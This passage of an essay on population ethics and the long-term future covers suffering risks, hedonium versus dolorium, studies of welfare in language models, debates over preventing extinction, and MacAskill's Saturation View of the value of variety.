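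P3 is more plausible. People get used to much of what they achieve, and a species that stayed satisfied would probably have lost out to one that didn't. But this is true of evolved minds, and someone designing a mind would think of removing the boredom in P3 among the first changes.

Schopenhauer also held that pain grows with intelligence, so that humans suffer more than animals and geniuses suffer most of all. This would be alarming if our successors were much cleverer than we are. A mind that can foresee its death or remember an insult for decades does have more to be unhappy about, but it also has more to look forward to and better means of getting out of trouble. Among humans, the evidence points the other way, if anything. Afia Ali and colleagues (2013) analysed a survey of 6,870 adults in England and found that those with the lowest measured intelligence reported the least happiness,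 partly because of poorer health and lower incomes.

Richard Dawkins has suggested that, contrary to Schopenhauer's view, less intelligent species might need more pain, because a slow learner may need a great deal of it to learn what a clever animal picks up from a little. This is speculation too, but it shows that intelligence could reduce an animal's need for pain as easily as it gives the animal more occasions for it.

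### Suffering we would not recognise

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries about minds unlike any that evolved. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He proposes that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself as a self, has some states that are bad from its own point of view, and can't recognize that its self-model is only a model. A system that meets the last condition can't step back from a bad state, because it experiences the state as its own.

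These conditions don't require tears, flinching or a nervous system. A machine might therefore suffer in ways for which humans have no concept, and its makers might copy it many times before anyone noticed. This seems possible, which is a reason not to infer that a future is free of suffering because nobody in it complains, but it doesn't show that such suffering is likely. The same reasoning allows for joys that we wouldn't recognise, so Metzinger also needs the view that preventing suffering matters more than creating joy.

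His conditions for suffering also suggest ways to prevent it. Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman (2020) propose designing conscious machines that don't identify with a self in the way that makes suffering possible, or changing how such machines learn. It is unclear whether these designs would survive competition, since a mind that doesn't take its failures personally might try less hard to avoid them, or might think more clearly about them.

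Researchers have begun to look for signs of good and bad states in existing AI systems. Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) adapted a trade-off test that biologists use on hermit crabs. They asked language models to score points in a game where the highest-scoring choice carried a stated penalty of pain, and some models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. But these models were trained on human writing, in which people avoid pain, so we would expect the same behaviour even if they felt nothing.

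Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared what language models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment. The two often agreed, but answers to a well-being questionnaire changed with the wording of the prompt, and the researchers were unsure whether they had measured welfare. Reports from brain emulations would be easier to believe, because we trust each other's reports on the basis of having similar brains, and emulations would have copies of those brains. Their reports would become less reliable if employers found that workers who say they are happy are easier to sell, since employers would then have a reason to produce emulations that say so whether or not it is true.

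## Whether the future as a whole should be presumed bad

Even reliable reports from emulated workers would cover only part of a post-human future, which might also contain wild animals, simulated people and minds of kinds we can't yet describe. People who argue about the whole future therefore tend to start from a presumption, a conclusion they hold until evidence changes their minds. Presuming that the future will be bad puts the burden of proof on optimists, so it matters what could justify that presumption.

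A base rate could justify a presumption. A doctor presumes that a cough comes from a cold because most coughs do. A known mechanism could also justify one. An engineer presumes that a neglected steel bridge is unsafe because rust weakens steel, even if nobody has built a bridge like it before. Someone who has neither might fall back on a rule for assigning probabilities without evidence, such as giving every horse in a race the same chance of winning.

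The rule for ignorance helps very little here, because its answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If we list only good and bad futures, the probability of a bad one is 1/2. If we add futures empty of experience, it is 1/3. If we then divide the bad futures into cruel ones and negligent ones, it goes back to 1/2, although we have learned nothing about the world. Even if we knew the probability, we would also need to know how good or bad each future would be. If nine futures in ten are slightly bad, at −1, and the tenth is very good, at 100, the average is 9.1. *Should we expect the future to be good* argues that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future, because so many unknown factors will interact to produce it. If so, that counts against presuming the future either good or bad.

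### Choosing which cases to generalise from

A base rate depends on which past cases we choose, and different choices lead to opposite conclusions. Most animals that ever lived were wild and died young. Anyone who judges the future by them will probably start out pessimistic, although Groff and Ng's corrected model leaves open whether suffering predominates even among wild animals.

Human history is mixed evidence on whether to presume the future bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid castes. These wrongs came from people's moral beliefs, not from a lack of resources, so greater wealth would not automatically have ended them. Still, many people in these societies may have been glad to be alive.

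Rich societies today look much better if we count only the people in them. But they also keep tens of billions of farm animals in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may outweigh most or all of what humans have gained.

The choice of class is partly a choice about whose experience counts and for how much. In *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours spreads through space. The result was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. If a human has 10^11 neurons and an insect has 10^5, the insect has a millionth of the human's weight under the first method and a thousandth under the second. In a future with 100,000 insects for each human, the insects together would count for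 a tenth as much as the humans under the first method and a hundred times as much under the second.

None of these classes closely resembles a post-human future. Wild animals feel whatever helped their ancestors to breed, while successors might choose how they and the minds they make will feel. Rich societies are closer in this respect, but they have existed for about two hundred years, and life on Earth could continue for hundreds of millions. Perhaps the most useful lesson from them is that people with great power over the world have mostly used it to make themselves better off, and have often cared little about those without it.

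### The case for expecting vast suffering

Pessimists rely mainly on mechanisms of this kind. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth has contained so far. Their paper, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argues that people with many different values have reason to prevent such outcomes. Tobias Baumann, who also writes about s-risks, divides them by their source:

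- Incidental suffering is a side effect of something else that powerful agents want. Factory farming is the present example, and a future one might be an industry that runs on conscious software and pays no attention to how the software feels.
- Deliberate suffering happens because someone intends it, out of sadism, hatred or a wish to punish, or in order to carry out a threat.
- Natural suffering happens without anyone's involvement, like the suffering of wild animals. Successors could multiply it by spreading wildlife to other planets, or leave it alone where they find it.

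Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or post-humans would cause more suffering than it reduces. He reasons that most ways colonists could reduce suffering have a counterpart that would increase it at least as much. For example, colonists might send Pearce's "cosmic rescue missions" to help animals on other planets, but they might also carry Earth's animals to planets that have none.

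This argument depends heavily on the size of the future population. If a humane civilisation made the worst experiences a thousand times rarer than they are now, but had a population a trillion times larger, there would be a billion times as many of those experiences. *Omelas and Space Colonization* uses being buried alive as its example, and asks why anyone who would not bury one person alive to create new happy people should let natural and social forces do so on their behalf. One answer is that people already accept something similar when they have children, since every birth carries a small chance of a terrible life. But parents usually hope to benefit the child who bears the risk, while colonists would be creating some minds that suffer and others that flourish.

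Tomasik's 70% estimate concerns only suffering. A future with a billion times as much suffering as today could also have a trillion times as much happiness, and he has reportedly granted that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering if we weigh the two at ordinary rates. Unless we give suffering much more weight than happiness, his estimate doesn't support a presumption that the future will be bad.

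### Whether suffering weighs more than happiness

It is easy to confuse the factual claim that the worst suffering is more intense than the best happiness with the moral claim that suffering matters more than happiness even when the two are equally intense.

*Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* supports the factual claim by arguing that most of us can't name a single happy event that we would accept an equal number of minutes of torture to experience. This seems true of humans. But evolution produced this imbalance, as Shulman and Bostrom argued, and a designer would not have to copy it. Our judgments may also be skewed because nobody has yet felt a pleasure as extreme as the worst pain.

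Magnus Vinding (2022) doubts that such a pleasure is possible. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, he considers the view that we act chiefly to get rid of bothersome needs and desires. On that view, there may be nothing better than a perfectly content state, just as a debtor who has repaid everything can't owe less. The best possible experience would then be the absence of anything unpleasant. Ordinary experience seems to count against this. For example, a woman sitting contentedly in her garden hears a favourite song and feels better still. Vinding's view would require that she had been slightly restless before the song began. That is possible, but it seems like a claim one would make only to save the theory.

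The moral claim can be weaker or stronger. Someone might give a unit of suffering twice the weight of a unit of happiness, or a hundred times, or hold that no amount of happiness makes up for torture. Christopher Belshaw defends an unusual version for wild animals. He argues that a pleasure at one moment of an animal's life can't outweigh a pain at another, and that existing is therefore bad for wild animals.

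### How a little deliberate happiness could outweigh the rest

Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) gives the most direct reason for optimism. Shulman uses "hedonium" to mean computer hardware engineered to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" to mean the equivalent for pain. Either would produce so much more feeling than animals, or computers used for other work, that a utilitarian could almost ignore everything else. Shulman starts by assuming that the two are equally efficient, because pleasure and pain make similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making. The future would then be good as long as successors made moderately more hedonium than dolorium. Quite weak benevolence might be enough to bring this about, as might the wish of some successors to become hedonium themselves.

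An invented example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose there is one unit of resources in total, and that ordinary activity produces at most one unit of suffering per unit of resources, while deliberately creating happiness produces 1,000 units of happiness per unit of resources. If successors spend 1% of their resources on creating happiness, they produce 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of it. Even if everything else they do produces the maximum suffering, that is only 0.99 units. Happiness then exceeds suffering by 9.01 units, and it would still exceed suffering if they spent only 0.1% on creating happiness.

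Cruelty can be equally efficient, however. If successors spend a share h of their resources on making happiness and a share c on making suffering, and k is the efficiency of both, then happiness outweighs suffering only when suffering has a weight below

W = kh / (kc + 1 − h − c)

With k at 1,000 and h at 1%, the break-even weight W falls quickly as cruelty grows:

| Share spent on cruelty | Units of happiness | Units of suffering, at most | Break-even weight |
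|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99 | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.99 | 5.0 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 5.99 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 10.98 | 0.9 |

If this future contains no cruelty, someone who gives suffering five times the weight of happiness should welcome it, but someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight should not. If cruelty has as large a share as happiness, even someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally should judge the future bad. There is no break-even weight for someone who thinks that happiness can never make up for torture.

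As k increases, W approaches h/c. So with efficient enough technology, the misery of ordinary activity hardly affects the result, and whether the future is good or bad overall depends on how the ratio of benevolence to cruelty compares with the weight one gives to suffering. This should reassure someone who worries mainly about the suffering of factory-farmed and wild animals, but not someone who worries about tyrants.

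#### Objections to the comparison

Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison means anything. He asks whether a joule of energy could produce more units of fear or more units of pride, and observes that we can't answer until someone defines the units. Some philosophers define a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference a person can notice. But hardware could then produce vast numbers of units without any intense suffering or enjoyment, which might seem like cheating. Knutsson also points out that hardware for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to build than hardware for producing pleasure, even if both cost the same to run.

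These difficulties are serious for anyone who wants an exact figure for k. They are less damaging to the basic idea that minds designed for happiness would be much happier than minds designed for something else, which most people would accept without a unit of measurement. But we need some way to compare pleasure with pain before we can say that a future is good overall, and a pessimist needs one too to predict that suffering will predominate.

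A reader of Shulman's post raised a different doubt about equal efficiency, arguing that far more physical states kill an organism than keep it healthy, and that horrible pain is easy to cause while great pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage because that was useful, and that artificial minds need not keep the connection. This seems right for a mind built only to be happy. A mind that must respond truthfully to the outside world would be harder to keep happy, because things around it would have to go well too.

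Another reader argued that if competition continues, successors will have little to spare for hedonium or dolorium, because both use resources that rivals would put into growth. In the example, if the shares for both fall well below 0.1%, ordinary activity again determines the result. So the efficiency argument holds only if at least some successors are free of the competition that Assadi describes and have resources left to use as they like.

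### Who would make happiness on purpose

The argument also depends on someone wanting the happiness. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill observes that people often pursue good things for their own sake, but seldom bad things. Parents, for example, want their children to be happy even if nothing else comes of it. Nearly all the people who pay for factory farming want cheap meat, and would be just as content if the animals felt nothing.

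Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that altruism will also gain influence over time. *Should we expect the future to be good* examines his argument. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones, and people who care about distant generations may have more children to influence them. After a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential people would be the heirs of those who cared what happened in a thousand years. Christiano expects such long-range concerns to be more altruistic than everyday ones. He doesn't think self-interest would fill the universe with happy people, but he suspects altruists would create most of its value even with 1% of the resources.

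A patient person is not necessarily benevolent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example of someone who wants more and more shrines to himself and is willing to wait for them. The essay also considers whether people give more away once they have all they need. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year. They give about $50 billion a year to charity, or roughly 6% of that income. This is discouraging for someone who worries about wasted potential, but 6% is sixty times the share that had to go to happiness in the example without cruelty. The comparison depends on how much of the giving would go to minds that exist purely to be happy, and at present almost nobody wants to create those.

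MacAskill's observation also has exceptions. Many people want wrongdoers to suffer even when nobody benefits, and some religious traditions describe punishments that never end. Threats are more troubling because they don't require anyone to value suffering. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over his resources, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat to keep her credibility. Bob becomes a better target the more he cares. A future with powerful altruists could therefore contain more dolorium than one in which nobody cared about suffering, and h and c might rise together.

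When a reader of his post raised this, Shulman asked whether threats of extreme suffering would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Perhaps they wouldn't, since a promise to do what the other party wants can also win cooperation, and it leaves both sides better off. Baumann has proposed that Bob could protect the animals by coming to care just as much about some harmless object, so that Alice would threaten to destroy that instead. It is unclear whether anyone could adopt such a concern sincerely enough to fool a clever blackmailer. Forethought admits that it has not studied threats closely, and that researchers hesitate to publish on the subject because the knowledge could encourage people to make threats.

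### Brauner and Grosse-Holz against DiGiovanni

Brauner and Grosse-Holz combine many of these considerations to ask whether we should try to prevent human extinction. The answer also depends on what would happen without us, so it can differ from a verdict on the future itself. They conclude that preventing extinction has positive expected value on most views that judge actions by their consequences. Anthony DiGiovanni denies that this result is robust, and disputes their ethical premises and their predictions about future civilisations. In a separate response, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also argue that preventing extinction could have negative value.

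Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main ethical premises are that welfare can be added up across individuals and that creating happy beings makes the world better. They accept that spreading through space has little value on views that give far more weight to preventing bad things than to creating good ones. The dispute over premises is therefore largely about how much credence such views deserve. Someone who gives them little credence but thinks the stakes are enormous if they are true could still side with DiGiovanni.

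Their case depends mainly on a prediction about what future agents will want. Those agents might value what we would value after long reflection, things we are indifferent to, or exactly what we consider bad. Since there are vastly more possible goals than opposites of ours, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think opposite goals are very unlikely. But successors won't draw their goals at random from all possible ones, and may inherit them from humans, who are capable of hatred and revenge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that most human preferences about other people are benevolent, which seems true, though the table above shows that a fairly small malevolent share could matter a great deal.

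Brauner and Grosse-Holz also have to allow for conscious "tools", minds that powerful agents create for some purpose and don't care about. They assume that the side effects on such minds would average out to zero, though they call this part of their argument speculative and give it little weight. The history of chickens is evidence against the assumption. Breeders who wanted more meat and eggs produced birds with chronic pain and put them in crowded sheds, and their wild relatives, the red junglefowl, probably live better. Companies might likewise develop conscious software in mild conditions and then put it to work in much harsher ones.

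Surviving would let our descendants decide whether to spread through space, when they may know much more than we do. This is a weaker reason to keep the option open than it sounds, because descendants wise and kind enough to refuse on moral grounds would probably have colonised space humanely anyway, while callous or cruel ones wouldn't refuse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this problem. When they modelled futures whose value mostly lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option added only 0.07.

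Brauner and Grosse-Holz's remaining arguments don't require the human future to be good. If we die out, another species or an alien civilisation may settle the same region. Suppose a pessimist values human colonisation at −10 and an alternative civilisation at −20, with a 30% chance that the alternative arrives if we are gone. Extinction is then worth 0.3 × −20 = −6, so survival is worse by 4 rather than 10. If the chance were 60%, extinction would be worth −12, and even this pessimist should want us to survive. Our successors might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Work to prevent extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes, after which a frightened and divided world might develop dangerous technology in a hurry. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this last benefit is worth about half as much as preventing extinction.

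The first two arguments depend on guesses about aliens, who might be kinder than we are or might not exist. The point about catastrophes is much firmer, and it gives people with very different expectations a shared reason to avoid wars and plagues. But it doesn't show that preventing extinction is the best use of anyone's effort. On that question, the practical disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. DiGiovanni recommends reducing s-risks and changing the direction of civilisation. The Sentience Institute similarly suggests moving some resources from risks that threaten the size of the future population to those that threaten its quality, for example by encouraging people to care about more kinds of beings.

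### Better than nothing but far from the best

Even if optimists are right about suffering, the future could still disappoint them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future with no obvious horrors could miss most of the value it might have achieved. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on an unspoiled Earth and beyond, with almost no suffering among animals or digital minds. It might still go badly wrong in one unnoticed way, such as a mistaken view of welfare, a ban on the most valuable experiences, or a decision to leave the other galaxies empty.

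Their model treats the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is 0.9^4 × 0.1, or about 0.07. With five factors, the expected value is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile reaches only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile reaches 0.48. If we treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good.

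These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent, but a civilisation that is wise about one moral question is probably wiser about others. If all five factors rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high. Since no factor can be negative, the model can't produce a future worse than nothing, so it gives a reason to expect waste but not to presume that the future will be bad.

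Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more generally from the kinds of value that moral theories recognise. On theories where value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society spanning the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because we could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. Achieving most of that value would also require using resources in nearly the best way, since the best uses may be far better than merely good ones.

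Many theories that put an upper limit on value are still hard to satisfy, because they require a good future to contain very little suffering. Suppose that x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which can never exceed 1, and that bad things count against a future by the same formula. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and none of bad. If we apply the formula to good and bad separately, the first is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, and the second is worth 5/6, or 0.83. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the first is worth 9/10 and becomes the better future. When good and bad are counted separately, a huge civilisation has to remove almost all suffering to do well.

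Subtracting the bad from the good first makes a near-best future much easier to reach, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it has a strange result. If a million good galaxies and a million bad ones of equal weight cancelled out, adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would turn the whole from worthless to nearly ideal. This is a fair objection to the formula, but someone who is sure that common-sense utopia would be close to ideal might reasonably trust that judgment more than any formula and conclude that we haven't yet found the right theory.

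Even if the target is small, people might aim at it. Forethought's companion essay considers whether they would agree on what is best. If there are moral facts, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it aren't moved to act on it. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same ones, even with unlimited time to reflect. The essay presents trade as more promising. Those who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works much less well between two groups that both want every galaxy for different purposes, and a few threats, if carried out, could undo the benefits of trade.

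MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised the figure to between 5% and 10%.

It is unclear what anyone should do about the missing 90%. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his own approach. He proposes working towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which a society could find its own way to a near-best future, rather than choosing an ideal future now and steering towards it. In a discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, one reader suggested that people disagree about what is best only because humanity hasn't thought it through. If so, time to think would be among the most valuable things a viatopia could provide.

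## Welfare and variety as measures of a good future

People who want the future to be happy can still disagree about whether it should contain many kinds of happy life or many copies of the best one. Almost every theory on which only welfare matters implies that the copies are better. This implication has never mattered much, because nobody could copy a person, and rulers who tried to make their subjects alike usually made them miserable. It would matter to a civilisation that could make such copies.

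Suppose there are enough resources for 100 minds. Minds of one design have a welfare of 100 each, and minds of a completely different design have 99. A hundred copies of the first have a total welfare of 10,000, while fifty of each have 9,950. On the total view, the hundred copies are better by half a percent, and nothing else about the second kind of mind could make up for that. If both designs had a welfare of 100, a mixture would be exactly as good as 100 copies of either.

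### From two plausible principles to a monoculture

The total view isn't the only one with this implication. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill's draft of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with the same vast population. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety better, but two principles that nearly all theories in this area include imply the opposite:

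- **Pareto:** If the same individuals exist in two worlds, and in one of them everyone is at least as well off and someone is better off, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** If two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

A poet might have a welfare of 90, an engineer 95 and a gardener 100. If the poet and the engineer became happier, so that all three had 100 but still led their own kinds of life, this would be an improvement by Pareto. The resulting group would be as good, by Anonymity, as three identical gardeners who each have 100. Three identical gardeners are therefore better than the original poet, engineer and gardener.

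Few people would object to making the poet and the engineer happier. The second step is doubtful because it treats three different lives as interchangeable with one life lived three times. Someone who cares about variety has to reject Anonymity and also limit Pareto. If the poet and the engineer could themselves have lived the gardener's life, then by Pareto alone, it would be better for all three to live it.

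The same reasoning applies to theories that give weight to average welfare or equality, since Homogeneity has higher average welfare and is perfectly equal. In *The Saturation View*, a forum post that introduced the draft, MacAskill (2026) notes that philosophers have discussed the total view's other problems at length but not this one.

In *The Saturation View*, a follow-up post, MacAskill answered comments on the draft. One reader suggested that the problem comes from a narrow idea of welfare. If friendship is part of what makes a life go well, and a friendship with your own duplicate is worth less than one with somebody different, then a world of duplicates has less welfare than it seems. To avoid this loss, a planner would have to copy whole communities. That would still be a monoculture, but a billion copies of a much improved Earth are not obviously worse than a billion different planets.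 This seems right, and it suggests that people dislike the copied-bliss world partly because each mind's life contains so little, and not only because that life is repeated so often.

### Whether variety is good in itself

A defender of the total view can agree that variety is valuable, but only as a means. Different minds discover different things and are less likely to share the same blind spots. Variety can also be a hedge for people who don't know what makes a life good, though uncertainty alone doesn't justify the hedge. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only bliss matters and a 40% chance that only understanding does. Devoting all resources to bliss has an expected value of 0.6, while splitting them evenly is certain to achieve 0.5. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore devote everything to bliss, and only someone who dislikes risk has a reason to split the resources.

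In Forethought's draft, MacAskill grants that variety is useful in both ways but doesn't think this explains away the intuition. He imagines a world that consists of one moment repeated endlessly. A different moment of love or insight, more wonderful than anything in human history, never happens there because the repeated one is very slightly better. He thinks such a world would have lost something tremendous.

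The idea goes back to Plato. Arthur Lovejoy, who traced its history in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), called it the principle of plenitude, which holds that a perfect creator would make every kind of thing that could exist. It helped theologians explain why God made worms as well as angels. Thomas Aquinas held that an angel is better than a stone, but that a universe with angels and other things is better than one with only angels. Leibniz wrote in his *Theodicy* (1710) that owning a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil would be a kind of poverty. But this example is doubtful, because the trouble with such a library is presumably that its owner has nothing else to read.

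MacAskill also appeals to choices within a life, arguing that most of us, if offered an extremely long one, would choose many wonderful experiences over one perfect moment repeated again and again, even if we were guaranteed never to be bored. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum post, doubts that anyone can imagine that guarantee, because nothing in human experience resembles a pleasure that never fades. We therefore picture ourselves getting bored and count the boredom against a life that by definition doesn't contain any. On his view, individuals want variety, so their welfare already includes it, and giving the world extra value for its variety would count it twice.

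*Population ethics and the value of variety* offers a better test, which uses amnesia to take memory out of the comparison. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, seems about twice as good as eating it once. It is less clear that seeing a great film twice in this way is twice as good as seeing it once. A musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes the same song again seems to have suffered something horrible, even if she enjoyed herself just as much the second time. So perhaps only some goods add up when they are repeated. By this test, a monoculture of pure sensation might lose little through repetition, while a monoculture of composers would lose a lot, because people who make things usually want to add something new.

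#### A benefit to nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is better. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. Two strangers might live on planets that will never be in contact. In one world, both spend the evening listening to the same symphony. In the other, one hears the symphony and the other watches a sunset that she enjoys just as much. Neither has any reason of her own to prefer one world to the other. It seems only an onlooker who could see both planets would care, and there is no such onlooker. Critics have called this imaginary onlooker a "reified referent", something that exists only in our language but that we treat as if it had a stake in the outcome.

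MacAskill replies that variety is valuable because of the pattern of the whole, not because it benefits anyone. Anyone who rejects all such values must also deny that nature, art or knowledge has any value apart from what it does for someone's welfare. He adds that the objection would have implausible implications within a single life. A person who chooses many good experiences over one perfect moment also makes some of her moments worse than they could have been, but we don't think this wrongs those moments.

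The first reply shows that his position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who already thinks that only welfare matters. The second depends on treating different people like stages of one life, which many philosophers regard as utilitarianism's central mistake. The critics have a similar problem, because nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare, so the total view also seems to need an onlooker. They can answer that a sum counts only things that somebody feels, whereas a discount for similarity depends on a relation that nobody feels. But the choice to add welfare, rather than average it or help the worst off first, isn't something anyone feels either.

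### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View turns the preference for variety into a formula. It assigns a value to a world in four steps:

1. Every experience has a type, which covers what it is like and what it is about but not how good it is. Types form a landscape in which similar ones are close together.
2. A good experience adds positive intensity to its own type and to types near it, in proportion to its welfare. A bad one adds negative intensity in the same way.
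3. A function f turns the intensity at each point into illumination. More intensity always means more illumination, but each addition counts for less than the one before, and the total never passes a fixed limit.
4. The value of the world is the positive illumination across the whole landscape minus the negative illumination.

In symbols, V = ∫ C(s) × f(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) × f(I⁻(s)) ds, where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative intensities at type s, and C(s) is the most value that type s can contribute.

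Forethought's draft illustrates this with a square grid of nine cells, each standing for one type, and the function f(x) = x/(1 + x). Each experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, except that barely good or barely bad experiences belong to the central cell and affect only that cell. Two red experiences have a welfare of 3 and 5, a purple one has 6, and a turquoise one has −4. Red is in a corner, so its total welfare of 8 adds 2 to each of four cells. Purple is beside it on the edge and adds 1 to each of six cells, including red's four. Four cells then have a positive intensity of 3 and so an illumination of 0.75, and two have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5, which makes 4 altogether. Turquoise is in another corner and gives four cells a negative intensity of 1, which makes 0.5 each and 2 altogether. The world is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

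The effect of variety is easier to see if nothing spills over. Ten units of welfare in one type are worth 10/11, or 0.91. Five units in each of two types are worth 5/6 + 5/6, or 1.67. One unit in each of ten types is worth 5. On the total view, all three worlds are equally good.

With this curve, one unit in each of two types is worth 1, which is more than any amount of welfare in a single type. That would be an absurd way to judge ordinary lives, so MacAskill prefers a curve that stays almost straight until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. One of his examples is x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k) with k = 10, which at half its maximum is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line. The view then closely matches the total view for any population we are likely to meet, and a second copy of a blissful mind is worth nearly as much as the first. The odd results now occur only among astronomical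 numbers of very similar minds.

MacAskill distinguishes his view from the idea that identical experiences are a single experience. If that were true, an exact copy would add nothing, but changing the colour of an object in the background would make the copy count in full. The best future could then consist of countless lives that differ only in such details, which would not satisfy people who dislike monoculture.

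A commenter worries that, in a world where a billion people have moderately good lives, the Saturation View might favour giving all the extra resources to one person, because nobody is yet living the life of a wealthy tycoon. MacAskill answers that welfare isn't part of an experience's type, so making one person better off adds no variety unless it also changes what that person's life is like. He accepts that an unequal world can be better than an equal one if it is varied enough.

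On this view, if human experiences occupy only a small region of the landscape, a future containing only humanlike lives, however diverse, would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. That is a reason to want minds very unlike ours, but also to keep some humans. A varied world may also require coordination, because individuals who each choose the best life for themselves might all choose the same one. MacAskill suggests that if they valued variety, they might all prefer an arrangement under which different groups lived very differently.

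### Barely good lives and tiny probabilities

Parfit showed that we can reach the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view, through small steps that look harmless. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 100. The first step raises them all to 101 and adds ten billion others at 1. This seems no worse, since everyone who already existed is better off and the new people have lives worth living. The second step puts all twenty billion people at 52. This seems better, since it raises the average from 51 and removes the inequality. If we keep taking these two steps, with small enough increases, we end with an immense population whose lives are barely worth living.

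MacAskill responds by rejecting both steps whenever they reduce variety. In the nine-cell example, a world with vast numbers of good experiences of every type is worth almost 9. Adding any number of barely good experiences improves it very slightly. But levelling everyone down to a barely good existence would put them all in the central cell, where their total value could never reach 1.

This works only if barely good experiences can illuminate just a limited part of the landscape, an assumption MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. Lammens thinks the assumption is an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be at least as diverse as excellent ones. In Forethought's draft, MacAskill offers two defences. The first is that the landscape only has to represent variety worth having, and our dislike of the repugnant conclusion is evidence that the variety among barely good lives isn't worth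 much. This is a respectable way to build a theory, but the theory then can't be independent evidence against the repugnant conclusion. The second is that some experiences have no barely good version. A flash of creative insight, unlike a bicycle ride, can't be only just pleasant. This defence is more persuasive, although it is a claim about possible minds based only on human ones.

It also works better for single experiences than for whole lives. A life with many ups and downs can contain every sort of joy and still be barely worth living, because equally varied pains cancel out most of the joy. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, because counting lives would mean favouring people with very unusual lives over people with common ones, even when the people with common lives were worse off and would gain more from help. He therefore accepts that a large enough population with up-and-down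 lives could be better than a population with excellent ones. He doesn't find this repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people agree.

Suppose a life has ten kinds of joy at 10 units each and 99 units of a single kind of agony, so that on balance it is barely worth living. On the simple curve, its joys add 9.09 and its agony subtracts 0.99, so if nobody else existed the world would be worth 8.10. Doubling the agony makes the life much worse than nothing, but the world is still worth about 8.10. With a straighter curve the same thing would still happen, but only in an enormous population.

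Other theories also avoid the repugnant conclusion. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, by Spears and Stefánsson, discusses a family of such theories in which additional lives count for less as the population grows. *Eigenism* (2026) is closer to MacAskill's proposal because it limits the value of newcomers on the grounds that they are redundant. If M barely happy strangers join a population of N, one factor in their total contribution is M/(N + M), which is 0.5 when they equal the existing population, 0.99 when they outnumber it 99 to 1, and never more than 1. The Saturation View adds a single explanation for several problems.

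One of those problems is fanaticism. On the total view, a gamble with a large enough prize is better than any certain outcome, however good that outcome is and however small the chance of winning. If the prize is more than a million times as good as the certain outcome, a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth more. The Saturation View blocks this because value has a ceiling. In the nine-cell example, a world worth 4.5 has half the maximum value, so it is better than any gamble that has less than an even chance of success and yields nothing if it fails. Diminishing returns without a ceiling would not be enough, because a logarithm also flattens out but rises without limit, so a large enough prize would still justify the gamble.

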